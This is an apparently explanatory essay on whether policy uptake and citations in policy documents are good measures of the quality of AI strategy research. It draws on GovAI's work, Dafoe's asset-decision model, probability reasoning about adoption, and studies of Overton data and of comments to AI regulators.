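# Policy Uptake and Citation as Measures of the Quality of AI Strategy Research

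## AI strategy research and why it is judged by its uptake

AI strategy research is work on what governments, companies and funders should do about advanced AI, and in what order of priority. Researchers mostly write it for people who have a decision to make, such as whether to regulate a type of model or which safeguards to require before its release. It is therefore natural to judge a paper by its uptake, meaning any observable use of its ideas by a decision-maker, from a passing mention to a rule in force. Research organisations point to uptake when they account for their work. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), for instance, the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, mentions a growing number of requests for expert input from AI companies and government bodies. Such requests show that somebody values the researchers, but it is harder to say whether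 they show that the advice is good.

### Questions, producers and users

The questions vary widely in scope. In 2025 GovAI researchers worked on what data governments need to understand AI's economic effects, which AI capabilities experts think would heighten biological risks, and why American firms are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe (2020) considers the larger question of how states might bring AI under international control if military competition over it became dangerous. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, divides the field into work that clarifies problems, work that identifies options for dealing with them, and concrete policy proposals. A proposal can appear almost word for word in a regulation, while a better understanding of a problem may change what an official does without leaving a written record.

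*AI policy and strategy research*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends several producers of this research, including the RAND Corporation; the Center for Security and Emerging Technology; the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the British government; and Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts trends in AI. Some producers are small. GovAI's research team, for example, grew from 11 people to 17 during 2025. *Framing AI strategy* (Zach Stein-Perlman, 2023) lists the users of the research as AI companies, states (above all the United States), standard-setting bodies, firms that supply computing power, and the community of people already worried about AI risk.

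The people who produce this research and the people who use it also overlap. Alumni of GovAI's training programmes have gone on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. Dafoe, GovAI's founding director, was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind by the time of a later interview with 80,000 Hours. An idea can therefore reach a company because the person who had it took a job there. That is a good route to influence, but it makes the company's adoption of the idea less independent evidence of the idea's quality than it looks from outside.

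### The missing feedback

Stein-Perlman defines a plan as good to the extent that it improves important decisions, in expectation, if someone tries to carry it out. This definition is hard to fault but almost useless as a test, because applying it requires knowing how the decisions would have gone without the plan, and then averaging over all the ways events might have turned out, when we can observe only one.

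Part of the difficulty is that AI strategy research takes a long time to test. GovAI's founders started from the premise that AI progress would probably transform the world in the coming decades, at a time when the most impressive systems played Go and Atari games. Ten years later, its director thinks the transformation has begun. The events of that decade confirmed the premise but did not show which of the policies people based on it were wise.

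Many of the events that matter are also rare or can happen only once, so experience provides little evidence about them. In a report, GovAI's Luca Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled a further ten percentage points of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. If AI did reach that level, ten years without such an epidemic would be only slight evidence for the lower rate, because the probability of such a decade is about 98.5% at that rate and about 90% at the higher one. Yet the difference between the rates amounts, on Righetti's estimate, to 12,000 expected deaths a year.

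Advice also changes the world it describes. If a government heeds a warning and the harm never comes, the record looks just as it would if the warning had been baseless. A warning can also help cause the harm. Dafoe argues that developers who perceive themselves to be in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. A paper that convinces them they are in a race might then help bring on the behaviour it warns about, however accurate its analysis. Stein-Perlman even suggests that researchers might study how to stifle certain ideas, and gives as possible examples the claim that powerful actors have an incentive to race and the call for a "Manhattan Project for AI". A researcher may therefore succeed in spreading an idea and be unable to tell whether that helped or did harm.

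Some parts of AI strategy research can be checked against reality quickly. When GovAI researchers asked specialists and forecasters about AI and biological risk, they found that language models had already passed capability thresholds that the experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. GovAI's estimate that a large data centre costs about the same in the Emirates as in the United States can be checked in a similar way when someone builds one there. But these checks only test facts and forecasts, and a strategist can get all the facts right and still recommend the wrong thing.

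### Why the author's record does not fill the gap

If outcomes cannot settle the matter, readers might judge the work by its author's reputation, which Neel Nanda argues against in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*. Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, and reports that audiences take his answers on the big picture of AI safety far too seriously because they respect his technical research.

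Nanda's main reason is the lack of feedback described above. An interpretability researcher's experiments show fairly soon when an idea is wrong. Someone who thrives on that kind of correction may do much worse without it, because they can form bad views about strategy and never see enough evidence to drop them. Strategy also requires knowledge that technical researchers were not selected for, such as how much extra cost governments and companies would accept for safer systems, or which company is likely to build the most powerful ones first. Nanda gives more weight to groundbreaking research, especially if a person has done it more than once, but he sees it more as evidence that they can pursue an ambitious goal than as evidence that they can tell which goals will matter.

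Nanda argues from experience and has no data on how the two skills go together. He is slightly inconsistent about the strength of the link, calling a research record "weak evidence" in his summary and "moderate evidence" further down. Neither would be enough for a reader to rely on. He adds that people's opinions often reflect those of the people they talk to most. Agreement among ten strategists who share an office may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among ten who formed their views independently.

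Uptake is attractive partly because these alternatives are poor. It is visible within months or years, and it does not rely on the author's own assessment. It is also connected to the purpose of the work, since advice that reaches nobody can hardly improve a decision. But much depends on how each person defines "impact", as one commenter remarked under *A lot of EA-orientated research doesn’t seem sufficiently focused on impact*, an online post about research in the effective altruism movement.

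### Dafoe and Leung on how research has an impact

In what Dafoe calls the asset-decision model, research has its effect in two stages. First it produces assets. Later, perhaps much later, those assets help a chief executive, general, diplomat or head of state make an important decision well. An asset can be a technical solution or a strategic insight, but also a shared perception of a risk, a competent adviser, or the credibility and connections that give the adviser access to the decision-maker.

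Dafoe describes a "product model" in which the value of research lies mainly in written answers to specific questions, as with research towards a vaccine. He thinks this model greatly understates the value of AI governance research, and guesses that perhaps 80% of that value comes from everything else: the expertise researchers acquire, the authority they gain, and the junior people they train and place. He calls this broader view the field-building model. For technical AI safety, he gives the written product a larger share of the value, but still less than half. The field-building model may not change what researchers should do from day to day, since trying to write good papers may still be the best way to build the field.

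His reasoning rests on the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. When governments attempted it in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on bargains, espionage, misunderstandings and personalities that no one could have planned for. The most serious proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost derailed it, and according to Dafoe, Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it poorly. Groves also did much to persuade American decision-makers that their nuclear monopoly would last a long time. This mistaken belief spread because he controlled the information about nuclear weapons and supplies. The plan's failure and the belief's spread had little to do with the merits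 of either. Dafoe concludes that any detailed plan for the international control of AI drawn up many years ahead is almost certain to fail, but that the people who tried to write it will be better prepared.

If the 80% figure is even roughly right, counting references to papers misses most of the value. But the figure is one person's estimate, given without a method, and that person was then the head of an institute that trains people. Dafoe points out that researchers have an incentive to tell the product story when they seek grants, but the director of a training institute also has some reason to prefer the alternative. Dafoe also accepts that the product model becomes more apt as problems become clearer and require written solutions. By that reasoning, the 80% share has probably fallen since 2020, now that companies are asking for help with their safety policies.

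A deeper worry is that almost any project meets the standard of field-building, because it leaves its authors more experienced and better connected. Authority is also an asset only if the people who hold it have good judgement, which is what is in doubt.

Jade Leung posed the evaluator's problem in the title of a 2019 talk, "How can we see the impact of AI strategy research?" Leung was then head of research and partnerships at GovAI, which the Future of Life Institute podcast *On the Governance of AI with Jade Leung* (2019) introduces as both researching AI governance and advising decision-makers. Stein-Perlman refers readers to the talk under two headings, making plans and spreading "memes and frames", meaning attitudes and ways of seeing an issue that would lead people to decide better. The influence of a plan is much easier to see, because an evaluator can compare the plan with what a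 government did. When a frame succeeds, everyone starts to talk that way, and after a while few people remember that someone introduced it.

### A ladder of uptake

Because "uptake" covers so much, the table ranks six degrees of it. Each has an invented example involving STREAM, a standard that GovAI researchers helped propose for how AI developers report their tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities.

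| Rung | What happens | How it might look for STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Decision-makers read or discuss the work | A company's safety team invites the authors to give a briefing |
| Citation | An official or company document refers to it | Government guidance on testing lists it in a footnote |
| Adoption of a label | Decision-makers take over its name or vocabulary | A company announces that its reports are "in line with STREAM" |
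| Adoption of substance | They commit themselves to its working content | The company's written policy requires the disclosures in the standard |
| Implementation | People carry out the commitment | The disclosures appear in the report on each new model |
| Effect | Something changes in the world as a result | Outside experts spot a danger that they would otherwise have missed |

Uptake doesn't have to follow the order of the rungs. A company can adopt the substance of a proposal without citing it, or adopt only the label. Some strategy research circulates only in private documents and could shape a decision without being publicly cited. The ladder also barely captures the value of the adviser Dafoe describes, who is ready when the crisis comes, because it measures the uptake of ideas and the asset in that case is a person.

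A higher rung is not always better evidence about the research. Decision-makers may look harder at research before adopting its substance than before citing it in a footnote, because adoption takes more effort. But by the time a rule is in force, lawyers, lobbyists and civil servants have all shaped it, so its fate reflects their work and interests as well as the quality of the original idea. The top rung also counts any effect, including bad ones.

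### Three kinds of use

How decision-makers use research matters as much as how widely it reaches them. From the 1970s onwards, the American evaluation scholar Carol Weiss studied how officials use social science. Evaluators still distinguish between instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use, a distinction that owes much to her work.

Instrumental use, the kind most people picture, is when a finding directly informs a particular decision. Some rules apply only to AI models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a training-compute threshold. GovAI researchers have forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds by 2028. A regulator would be using that forecast instrumentally if they changed the threshold in a draft rule after seeing how many models it would cover.

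In conceptual use, research changes how someone understands an issue, often slowly and without any one decision that can be traced to it. Dafoe, for example, distinguishes misuse and accidents from structural risks, which are harms that are hard to blame on any one person or group, such as the urban sprawl that followed the combustion engine. An official who absorbed this idea might start to ask how AI alters competition between states as well as who might abuse it, and might never think to cite the source. Weiss thought such gradual influence was common, and it is the kind evaluators are most likely to miss.

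In symbolic use, the decision comes first and the research is cited afterwards to support it. A politician who had always opposed building American data centres abroad could quote GovAI's finding that the Emirates have no clear cost advantage, and leave out the warning that the estimate is provisional. The politician would have learned nothing from the study, but the quotation would be easy to find and would look the same in a list of policy citations as one from someone whose mind the study had changed.

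A funder or reader usually sees only the traces that research leaves, such as a footnote, a borrowed phrase, or a clause in a company's policy. How much should evidence at each level of uptake change their opinion of the work?

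## Influence and correctness as separate virtues

A reader assessing research might want to know whether it changed anything, whether it was right, whether its author reasoned well, or whether it helped the people who received it. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so evidence for one supports another only if something links them.

### Four definitions

The influence of a piece of research is the difference it made to what someone believed or decided. Influence is harder to establish than use because it depends on what would have happened without the research. A writer at On Think Tanks, a website about policy research organisations, describes several ways a policymaker can do what a study recommends even though the study had little or no influence on the choice. They might have made the same choice anyway and used the study only symbolically, or picked up the idea from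 another organisation proposing it. The study may also have only brought the decision forward, though in AI a year's head start could matter a good deal. The Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative's *University Policy Impact Census*, which counts citations of each university's research in government documents, comes with a warning that it "measures use, not intent or influence".

Correctness is whether a paper's claims are true and its recommendations are sound. Ex ante quality is how well the author reasoned from the evidence available at the time, so later events can show that a paper was incorrect without lowering its ex ante quality. Usefulness is how much the research helps a particular person do what they are trying to do, whether or not their aim is a good one.

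Influence and correctness can each occur without the other. Suppose a think tank misreads a spreadsheet and reports that nearly all serious AI incidents involve models that anyone can download. A minister who wants fewer incidents believes this and drops a planned reporting rule for all other models. The report influenced policy, even though it was false and careless and set the minister back. Now suppose a blogger guesses, for no good reason, that AI companies' internal use of new models will cause more trouble than the models' public release. The guess turns out to be correct, but it has no influence because nobody reads it.

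Suppose a team studies ten years of training costs, concludes that only five companies will be able to afford the most capable models in 2030, and advises a regulator to license those five. A month later someone publishes a much cheaper training method, forty companies enter the market, and the regulator never opens the report. The report had high ex ante quality, but it was wrong, changed nothing and helped nobody. Work can also be useful without having any of the other virtues. A politician might save an afternoon's work by taking an invented statistic from a shoddy pamphlet and using it in a speech to supporters who already agree with her.

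### True reports that do harm and mistaken ones that help

Research that is both influential and correct can still do harm. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) gave the name "information hazard" to a risk that arises from spreading true information. Suppose an analyst correctly reports that a rival country's leading laboratory is eight months ahead. Her government believes her, cuts its safety testing from six months to six weeks to catch up, and releases a model with a dangerous flaw that the longer tests would have found.

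Dafoe's point that a perceived race tempts developers to cut corners has some experimental support, at least for those who are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a study in which people in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. The study tested whether these choices depended mainly on the level of risk, the person's own attitude to risk or the state of the race, and found that falling behind drove unsafe development. A simplified game differs greatly from a government or an AI company, but the result makes the analyst's predicament more plausible.

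Sound recommendations can sometimes prevent the harm that follows when a government draws the wrong conclusion from an analyst's correct facts. But a recommendation can also be sound for the government that receives it and bad for everyone together. Suppose two states each rank the outcomes of an AI race from 4 (best) to 1 (worst): racing while the other holds back is 4, mutual restraint is 3, a race between both is 2, and holding back while the other races is 1. An adviser to either state can truthfully say that racing is better whatever the rival does, since it yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. If both governments follow this advice, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have had under mutual restraint.

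This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view of the situation to people who favour racing towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match humans at most tasks. The paper rejects the view, arguing that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters suppose and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. If the paper is right, the advice was mistaken from the start, so this is not a case of correct analysis doing harm. Where the dilemma is real, though, an evaluator who calls the advice correct has to specify whom it is correct for.

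A mistaken paper can also do some good. Suppose a researcher argues that inspecting data centres is pointless because a company could hide a large training run by spreading it across many small sites. Engineers who set out to refute this show that traffic between the sites would reveal the run, and in doing so they work out what inspectors should measure, which improves the inspection regime. On Think Tanks' *Even the mighty get it wrong* (2012), prompted by think tanks' failure to understand the Arab Spring, argues that evaluators who look only at policy influence overlook contributions such as improving political debate. Still, much of the credit for the better inspections belongs to the engineers. If they had not responded, the same paper might have persuaded a government to give up on inspections.

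### The proxy argument

These cases show that influence and correctness can come apart, but the two might still go together on average. In that case someone who cannot judge a paper directly could use its adoption as a proxy, something measurable that stands in for something that is not. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. The people who adopt research want good advice.
2. They can recognise good advice when they see it.
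3. They are free to act on it.
4. Therefore the research they adopt is better, on average, than the research they leave alone.

Officials have reason to want good advice, because they bear the consequences of bad advice and the researchers who give it mostly do not. The writer at On Think Tanks observes that a policymaker who chooses badly is likely to lose their job, while the researchers move on to their next project. Esterling (2004) argues in *The Political Economy of Expertise* that interest groups also encourage the US Congress to assess research and to enact policies that are likely to succeed. These incentives are weaker for AI strategy when the consequences arrive after the official has left office.

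Adopters may also want research for symbolic use, which the political scientist Christina Boswell divides into making a government look competent and adding weight to a position it already holds. In her study of immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Commission, much, and probably most, of the research that policymakers used served one of these purposes. Boswell (2014), in *Research impact on policy-making is often understood in instrumentalist terms*, says this may be less true of technical fields, which could include parts of AI policy. She also expects governments to advertise research when they want its authority and to say little about research that changed their plans. If she is right, the uptake that outsiders notice comes disproportionately from officials who wanted the research for its authority.

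The best reason to think that decision-makers can tell good advice from bad is that they know things outsiders do not. An AI company has test results for unreleased models, an intelligence agency may know a rival's plans, and a civil servant knows which rules her department could enforce. When such people adopt a proposal, their decision reflects information that even a careful reader of the paper would lack. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* also describes a study of congressional hearings and the environmental movement in which the legislature listened to the organisations with the most expertise. This is some evidence that legislators look for expertise, although an expert organisation can still write a bad paper.

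GovAI, however, reports that decision-makers often lack essential information even about what current AI systems can do, and that government bodies normally have little in-house expertise. GovAI has some reason to say this because it supplies expertise, but the problem exists regardless, since the people who most need advice about AI are often the least able to judge it. They may instead rely on whether they trust the author. The writer at On Think Tanks suspects that this trust usually comes from personal networks, other people's opinions, and whether the proposal fits what the policymaker already believes.

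Adopters vary greatly in their freedom to act. The executives of an AI company can rewrite its safety policy without waiting for a legislature. Members of Congress face pressure from their districts and from interest groups, and *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis* (2019) cites Jones's 1976 argument that the institution is too political to use unbiased evidence in its decisions. Party also affects who gets a hearing, since Democrats in Congress commonly invite liberal think tanks as witnesses and Republicans invite conservative ones, according to On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* (2024).

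The same article gives the example of Peru, where schools stayed closed for two years during the COVID-19 pandemic, longer than in any other country. For most of that time, the education ministers were former directors of two of the country's leading think tanks. Even people who know research well may be unable to act on it in office, though the article concedes that Peru's experts never made a convincing case against the closures.

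Kareem Makhlouf of the New Lines Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, explains in On Think Tanks' *The drive to impact starts downstream* (2026) that his organisation identifies the policymakers who will be a report's main audience before writing it. The staff consider what interests these people, whom they know and how likely they are to support the work. This is sensible for a think tank that wants to be heard, but it means that a report may be designed around the same receptive minister who later judges it.

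### How much adoption should change a reader's mind

The premises do not have to hold everywhere. Adoption is evidence of quality as long as decision-makers are more likely to adopt good research than poor research, which is something that empirical studies can test. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more likely they are, and a standard formula from probability theory gives the relation:

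**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds that a paper is good before the reader learns that anyone adopted it, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that decision-makers adopt a good paper divided by the probability that they adopt a poor one. "Good" can mean correct or well reasoned, as long as the reader keeps to one meaning, since the ratio may differ between them.

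Suppose that 30% of AI strategy papers are good, and that decision-makers adopt 20% of the good ones and 10% of the poor ones. Out of 1,000 papers, they adopt 60 of the 300 good ones and 70 of the 700 poor ones, so 60 of the 130 adopted papers, or about 46%, are good.

Adoption raises the probability that the paper is good by a factor of about 1.5, but most adopted papers are still poor. To raise the probability from 30% to 90%, good papers would have to be 21 times as likely as poor ones to be adopted. It is hard to imagine ministers or executives judging papers that well when the events they discuss have not happened yet.

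The formula also helps to show how much each objection weakens the proxy argument. Bad timing may not weaken it at all. If half of all papers, good and poor alike, arrive too late to be used, the adoption rates fall to 10% and 5% but the ratio is still 2. Personal access does more damage if it gets papers adopted regardless of their quality. If one paper in ten is adopted because its author knows the minister, and the rest are adopted at the original rates, the overall rates become 28% and 19%, the ratio drops to about 1.5, and an adopted paper has only a 39% chance of being good. The ratio also depends on what the adopter stands to gain from the idea, and it can fall below 1, in which case adoption is evidence against the quality of the research.

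A paper's failure to be adopted is usually even weaker evidence about its quality. The likelihood ratio is then the probability that decision-makers don't adopt a good paper, divided by the probability that they don't adopt a poor one. In the first example this is 80/90, which lowers the probability that the paper is good from 30% to about 28%. In the table, the overall adoption rate varies, but the starting probability stays at 30% and good papers remain twice as likely to be adopted as poor ones.

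| Good papers adopted | Poor papers adopted | Chance that an adopted paper is good | Chance that an unadopted paper is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 46% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 46% | 27.6% |
| 6% | 3% | 46% | 29.3% |
| 2% | 1% | 46% | 29.8% |

Being passed over is a bad sign for a paper if decision-makers take up nearly every good one. It is almost no evidence of poor quality if they take up hardly any papers, because then they pass over nearly all the good ones too.

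The lower rows are closer to real conditions. In *Science cited in policy documents* (2024), Fang, Dudek and colleagues matched 18.3 million academic publications from 2010 to 2019 with a large database of policy documents. They found that 3.9% had at least one policy citation, which matches the overall rate in the table's third row. The share was 12.34% in the social sciences and humanities, but only 0.93% in mathematics and computer science. Only 0.78% of publications from 2019 had a policy citation by June 2020, compared with 6.47% of those from 2010. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) reviews earlier studies that used a different database and put the overall share at 0.32% and 1.12%. Citing research takes much less commitment than adopting it, so adoption rates are presumably lower than any of these figures.

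Failure to adopt a paper is stronger evidence that it is poor if decision-makers read it first. Suppose that decision-makers in the first example read only a quarter of all papers, then adopt 80% of the good ones they read and 40% of the poor ones. The overall adoption rates are still 20% and 10%. If they read a paper and rejected it, the chance that it is good falls to 12.5%, whereas the chance for a paper they never opened stays at 30%. An author whose work has not been adopted can therefore learn more from one official who read and rejected it than from many who never saw it.

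### Whether research should be useful or influential

Some people who study think tanks would rather not measure influence at all. *Not influential but useful* argues that think tanks overstate their influence, partly to attract funders and staff, and that political and economic forces always outweigh their recommendations. For instance, think tanks across the political spectrum argued against Brexit, and British voters chose it anyway. The article concludes that a think tank's success should be judged by its usefulness, and suggests finding out how policymakers, journalists and funders use the think tank's services and whether they value them.

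As an easier check, the article describes the warning signs Guy Lodge looked for at the Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning British think tank. He took notice if the usual funders turned down too many new projects, the Conservative government of the day went more than a week or two without calling the institute in, or the progressive media stopped picking up its work. Tracking these signs has an advantage over measuring influence because it doesn't require working out what the government would have done otherwise.

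Usefulness may be a worse guide to correctness, though. Some of the services in the article, such as supplying evidence to officials who have no time to gather it, depend on good research. Others do not, such as letting bankers meet finance ministers at events, giving politicians somewhere to go when they lose office, and floating untested ideas that a politician can disown if they fail. An AI policy institute could do these things very well while being wrong about AI. Lodge's signs measure demand for an institute's work, and people can want research because it is convenient.

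The article drew a reply on the same site, On Think Tanks. *Think Tanks and Impact* (2025) argues that think tanks do have influence, but that it builds up over years and evaluators look for it too narrowly. The reply is still cautious about self-reported success. In a 2024 survey, 77% of participating think tanks said they had directly influenced specific policies, but the survey did not establish how they knew. The reply also treats unlimited uptake as a warning sign. Officials who adopt a think tank's suggestions without examining them may belong to a weak institution, or the think tank may be serving a funder's interests.

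*A lot of EA-orientated research doesn't seem sufficiently focused on impact* comes close to arguing that strategy research has hardly any value if it reaches no decision-maker, at least when its purpose is to change what decision-makers do. Its example is AI governance, which had few if any proposals ready for policymakers to use when ChatGPT appeared, despite years of funding. On this view, fundamental research might pay off eventually, but funders should discount it more the longer the chain of events between a paper and its effect. Sarek, in *How to do research that matters*, makes the related complaint that studies of amusingly pointless questions also have the usual marks of quality, such as peer review and large samples.

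This view is a fair criticism of researchers who never ask who might use their work. It is less convincing as a test of individual papers, because research can reach decision-makers indirectly. One commenter on the post, who works in AI governance, estimates from experience that "roughly 0% of decision-makers" read academic research. They learn from staff, consultants and newsletters instead, so a paper can influence a minister who has never heard of it.

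Demand may also come late. Dye, in a draft paper on policymakers' use of academic work, argues that policy organisations concentrate on problems that already have political attention, because their clients and donors reward them for it. Academics answer to peer reviewers and are more likely to build up expertise before the attention arrives. The post's author agrees that it can be worth becoming the expert decision-makers will later call on, but would still prefer researchers to choose topics likely to become mainstream.

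Wide readership does not guarantee that strategy work is valuable, even if unread work has little value. A bad recommendation does more harm when more people read it. Funders therefore have to care about uptake and correctness separately, and cannot use a high score on one to excuse a low score on the other.

The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian funder, has tried to build such a standard into its evaluations. *Research Quality Plus* (Ofir, Schwandt and colleagues, 2016) sets out the framework, which treats scientific merit as necessary but not sufficient for good research. Evaluators also rate whether the work is original and relevant, whether the researchers considered its possible harms, and whether its findings are accessible, timely and practical enough for someone to act on. Researchers have little control over whether anyone does, so the framework rates how well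 they position their work for use, not whether it is used. An AI strategy paper could therefore score well before any government had read it.

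## What a citation in a policy document records

A policy citation is a reference to research in a document from a government, international body or think tank, and it is the easiest trace of research to count. Governments and funders expect researchers to show that their work affects policy, and a citation count from a database is a convenient response. But the same count can mean very different things, depending on who cited the research and why.

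### How Overton and Altmetric find citations

Most large studies of policy citation rely on one of two databases. Altmetric counts mentions of research in the news, on social media and in policy documents, while Overton, launched in 2019, specialises in policy documents. Overton's software scans the full text of each document for strings that look like references and picks out details such as the title and year. It then searches Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, for a matching work and records its DOI, a permanent identifier. Overton finds more references to research in policy documents than Altmetric does. This helps to explain why Fang and colleagues, who used Overton, found policy citations for a larger share of papers than the earlier studies, which used Altmetric.

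Overton defines policy documents as those "written primarily for or by policymakers" and published by a policy-focused source. The word "for" makes the definition broad enough to cover both a ministry's white paper and a think tank report that no ministry asked for or read.

The method also misses many real references, partly because Overton's developers preferred omissions to false matches. The software has trouble with works that have no DOI and with Chinese and Japanese documents, which often cite local literature in a different style. The index has few documents from before 2009 and relatively few from Africa, Latin America and Asia outside Japan.

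Some of these gaps matter particularly for AI strategy research. If an institute posts a report on its own website without a DOI, Overton can record a government's reference to it only if it also indexes the report as a policy document. Overton does not track AI companies as a type of source, so a citation in a company's safety policy would normally not add to a paper's count.

### Think tanks in the count

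In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Biegzat Murat and colleagues analysed the 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025. Only 7.7% cited a scholarly work. The share was 4.7% among government documents and 31.0% among think tank documents. The last column of the table combines their figures to show where the documents that cite research come from.

| Type of source | Share of all documents | Share of its documents that cite research | Share of all documents that cite research |
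|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% | about 52% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% | about 22% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% | about 24% |
| Repositories and NGOs | 0.3% | 68.3% | about 3% |

Think tanks produce 6% of the documents in the index but nearly a quarter of those that cite research. If a paper's citations followed this pattern, about one in four of the documents citing it would come from a think tank, which has no power to adopt policy.

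Some of those organisations may be citing themselves. Haunschild, Williams and Bornmann (2025), in *The influence of public policy and administration expertise on policy*, point out that many think tanks publish both scientific papers and policy documents, and probably cite their own papers in their policy documents. If an institute published a paper on export controls for AI chips and cited it in ten later briefings, a simple count would give the paper ten policy citations even if nobody outside the institute had read it.

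Citations by think tanks still have some value, because officials often get their science second-hand. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) examined about 81,000 policy documents that American government bodies had cited. The documents that referred to scientific work came most often from think tanks, while those that did not usually came from other parts of government.

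The low figure for governments also doesn't prove that officials ignore research. Governments release huge numbers of routine documents, sometimes because freedom of information laws require it, and most of these have no reason to cite a study. Haunschild and colleagues distinguish documents that researchers write to inform a decision from those that policymakers write to record one. The first kind needs a long list of references to show that its evidence is sound. Policymakers writing the second kind may leave references out to make the text easier to read, or because convention discourages them. Murat and colleagues found that documents on legal topics were the least likely to cite research. A paper could shape an AI statute without being cited in it, and still be cited with three hundred others in a literature review that changed nothing.

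A raw count gives all these citations the same weight. More than 90% of the documents in Overton have no scholarly references, 1% have at least 32, and one has 14,633. One of those 14,633 references adds as much to a paper's total as the only reference in a minister's decision.

Citation totals also depend on the date of the search. When Fang and colleagues used Overton in June 2020, it held 2.73 million documents, of which about 14.5% cited research. The January 2023 version that Haunschild and colleagues used held 6.4 million, of which about 12.4% cited research. By June 2025 the share had fallen to 7.7%, but the number of documents that cited research had risen from roughly 400,000 to 1.35 million in five years. Much of the fall in the share may come from the government documents that Overton has added. Overton's expansion may also explain why an author's citations tripled over the same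 period, so it's safer to compare papers of the same age and field on the same day.

### Who cites whom

People who write policy documents tend to cite people like themselves. Haunschild and colleagues describe a study by Pattyn, Gouglas and De Leeuwe of the policy appraisals that preceded Brexit, in which academics cited more academic sources, public servants more government sources, and think tank researchers more think tanks. They also describe a Norwegian study by Christensen and Hesstvedt of reports by government-appointed expert groups. Government white papers were more likely to cite a report if the group that wrote it included more politicians. Reports from groups with more academics were cited more in later advisory reports, but not in the white papers.

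In the United States, citation also depends on which party controls the chamber. Kim and colleagues compared about 33,000 House and 16,000 Senate committee documents from periods of Democratic and Republican control, adjusting for subject and for trends over time. Committees drew more on left-leaning think tanks when Democrats held the chamber and more on right-leaning ones when Republicans did. The pattern was clearer in the House. An institute's citations in Congress can therefore rise or fall after an election even if the quality of its work hasn't changed.

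Think tanks also favor their own side when they cite each other. Left-leaning ones cited each other about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and right-leaning ones cited each other more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. The left-leaning group became steadily more insular between 1998 and 2021, while the right-leaning group showed no clear trend. Many citations from one camp are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because they may not be independent of each other, like the opinions of strategists who share an office.

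An earlier study by Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) found a similar split in the scientific papers that congressional committees and think tanks cite. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of those papers were cited by both political sides. The figure is low partly because papers get few policy citations. In Fang and colleagues' data, papers with any policy citations had 2.3 on average, and a paper with only one cannot have been cited by both sides. Even if two parties picked papers at random from the same literature, many papers would be cited by only one of them.

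The division seems somewhat weaker among documents that draw on science. Kim and colleagues found that think tanks were less likely to cite their own side when both documents drew on scientific research, and less likely still when that research was highly cited. Instead of citing the other side much more, they turned to organisations without a clear ideology, such as RAND. Kim and colleagues do not claim that science caused this, since less divisive subjects may attract more scientific work.

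### Evidence that commenters put before AI regulators

The best evidence specific to AI comes from public comments to American federal agencies. Before issuing a rule, an agency generally has to publish a draft and invite comments. It may also request information without proposing a rule. Each proposal or request has a public file called a docket. Tran and colleagues searched for dockets closely related to AI and kept 40, from ten agencies, that had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. These dockets had drawn 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed very short comments, mass campaigns and files without usable text. They used a language model to extract the references, and roughly four in five of the items it found matched their own annotations.

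A citation in a comment submitted to a regulator comes from the commenter, not the regulator. It shows what a company, university or campaign group wanted officials to see, and it would be in the docket even if no official had opened the comment.

Businesses supplied less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, which were also the most common type of source overall. A database that relies on DOIs would miss most website citations.

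Tran and colleagues argue that this complicates the fear of "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. Their point is fair for citations, but a company can describe tests of its own unreleased models without citing anything, and a regulator may find that description harder to check than a journal reference.

Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 55.8% cited their own organisation's work at least once. The researchers counted a self-citation whenever someone at the commenter's organisation was an author of the cited source. The top 38 commenters made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8%), or about 55 each, compared with an average of 2.3 for everyone else.

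The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. The study found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how often they cited themselves, so the habit belongs to particular organisations. It isn't always a bad one, since a group that has done the only study of a question has good reason to mention it. But when an author cites their own paper, the citation is no evidence of what an independent reader thought of it. If a think tank posts its comment on its own website, these references may even count as policy citations, because a comment is a document written for policymakers.

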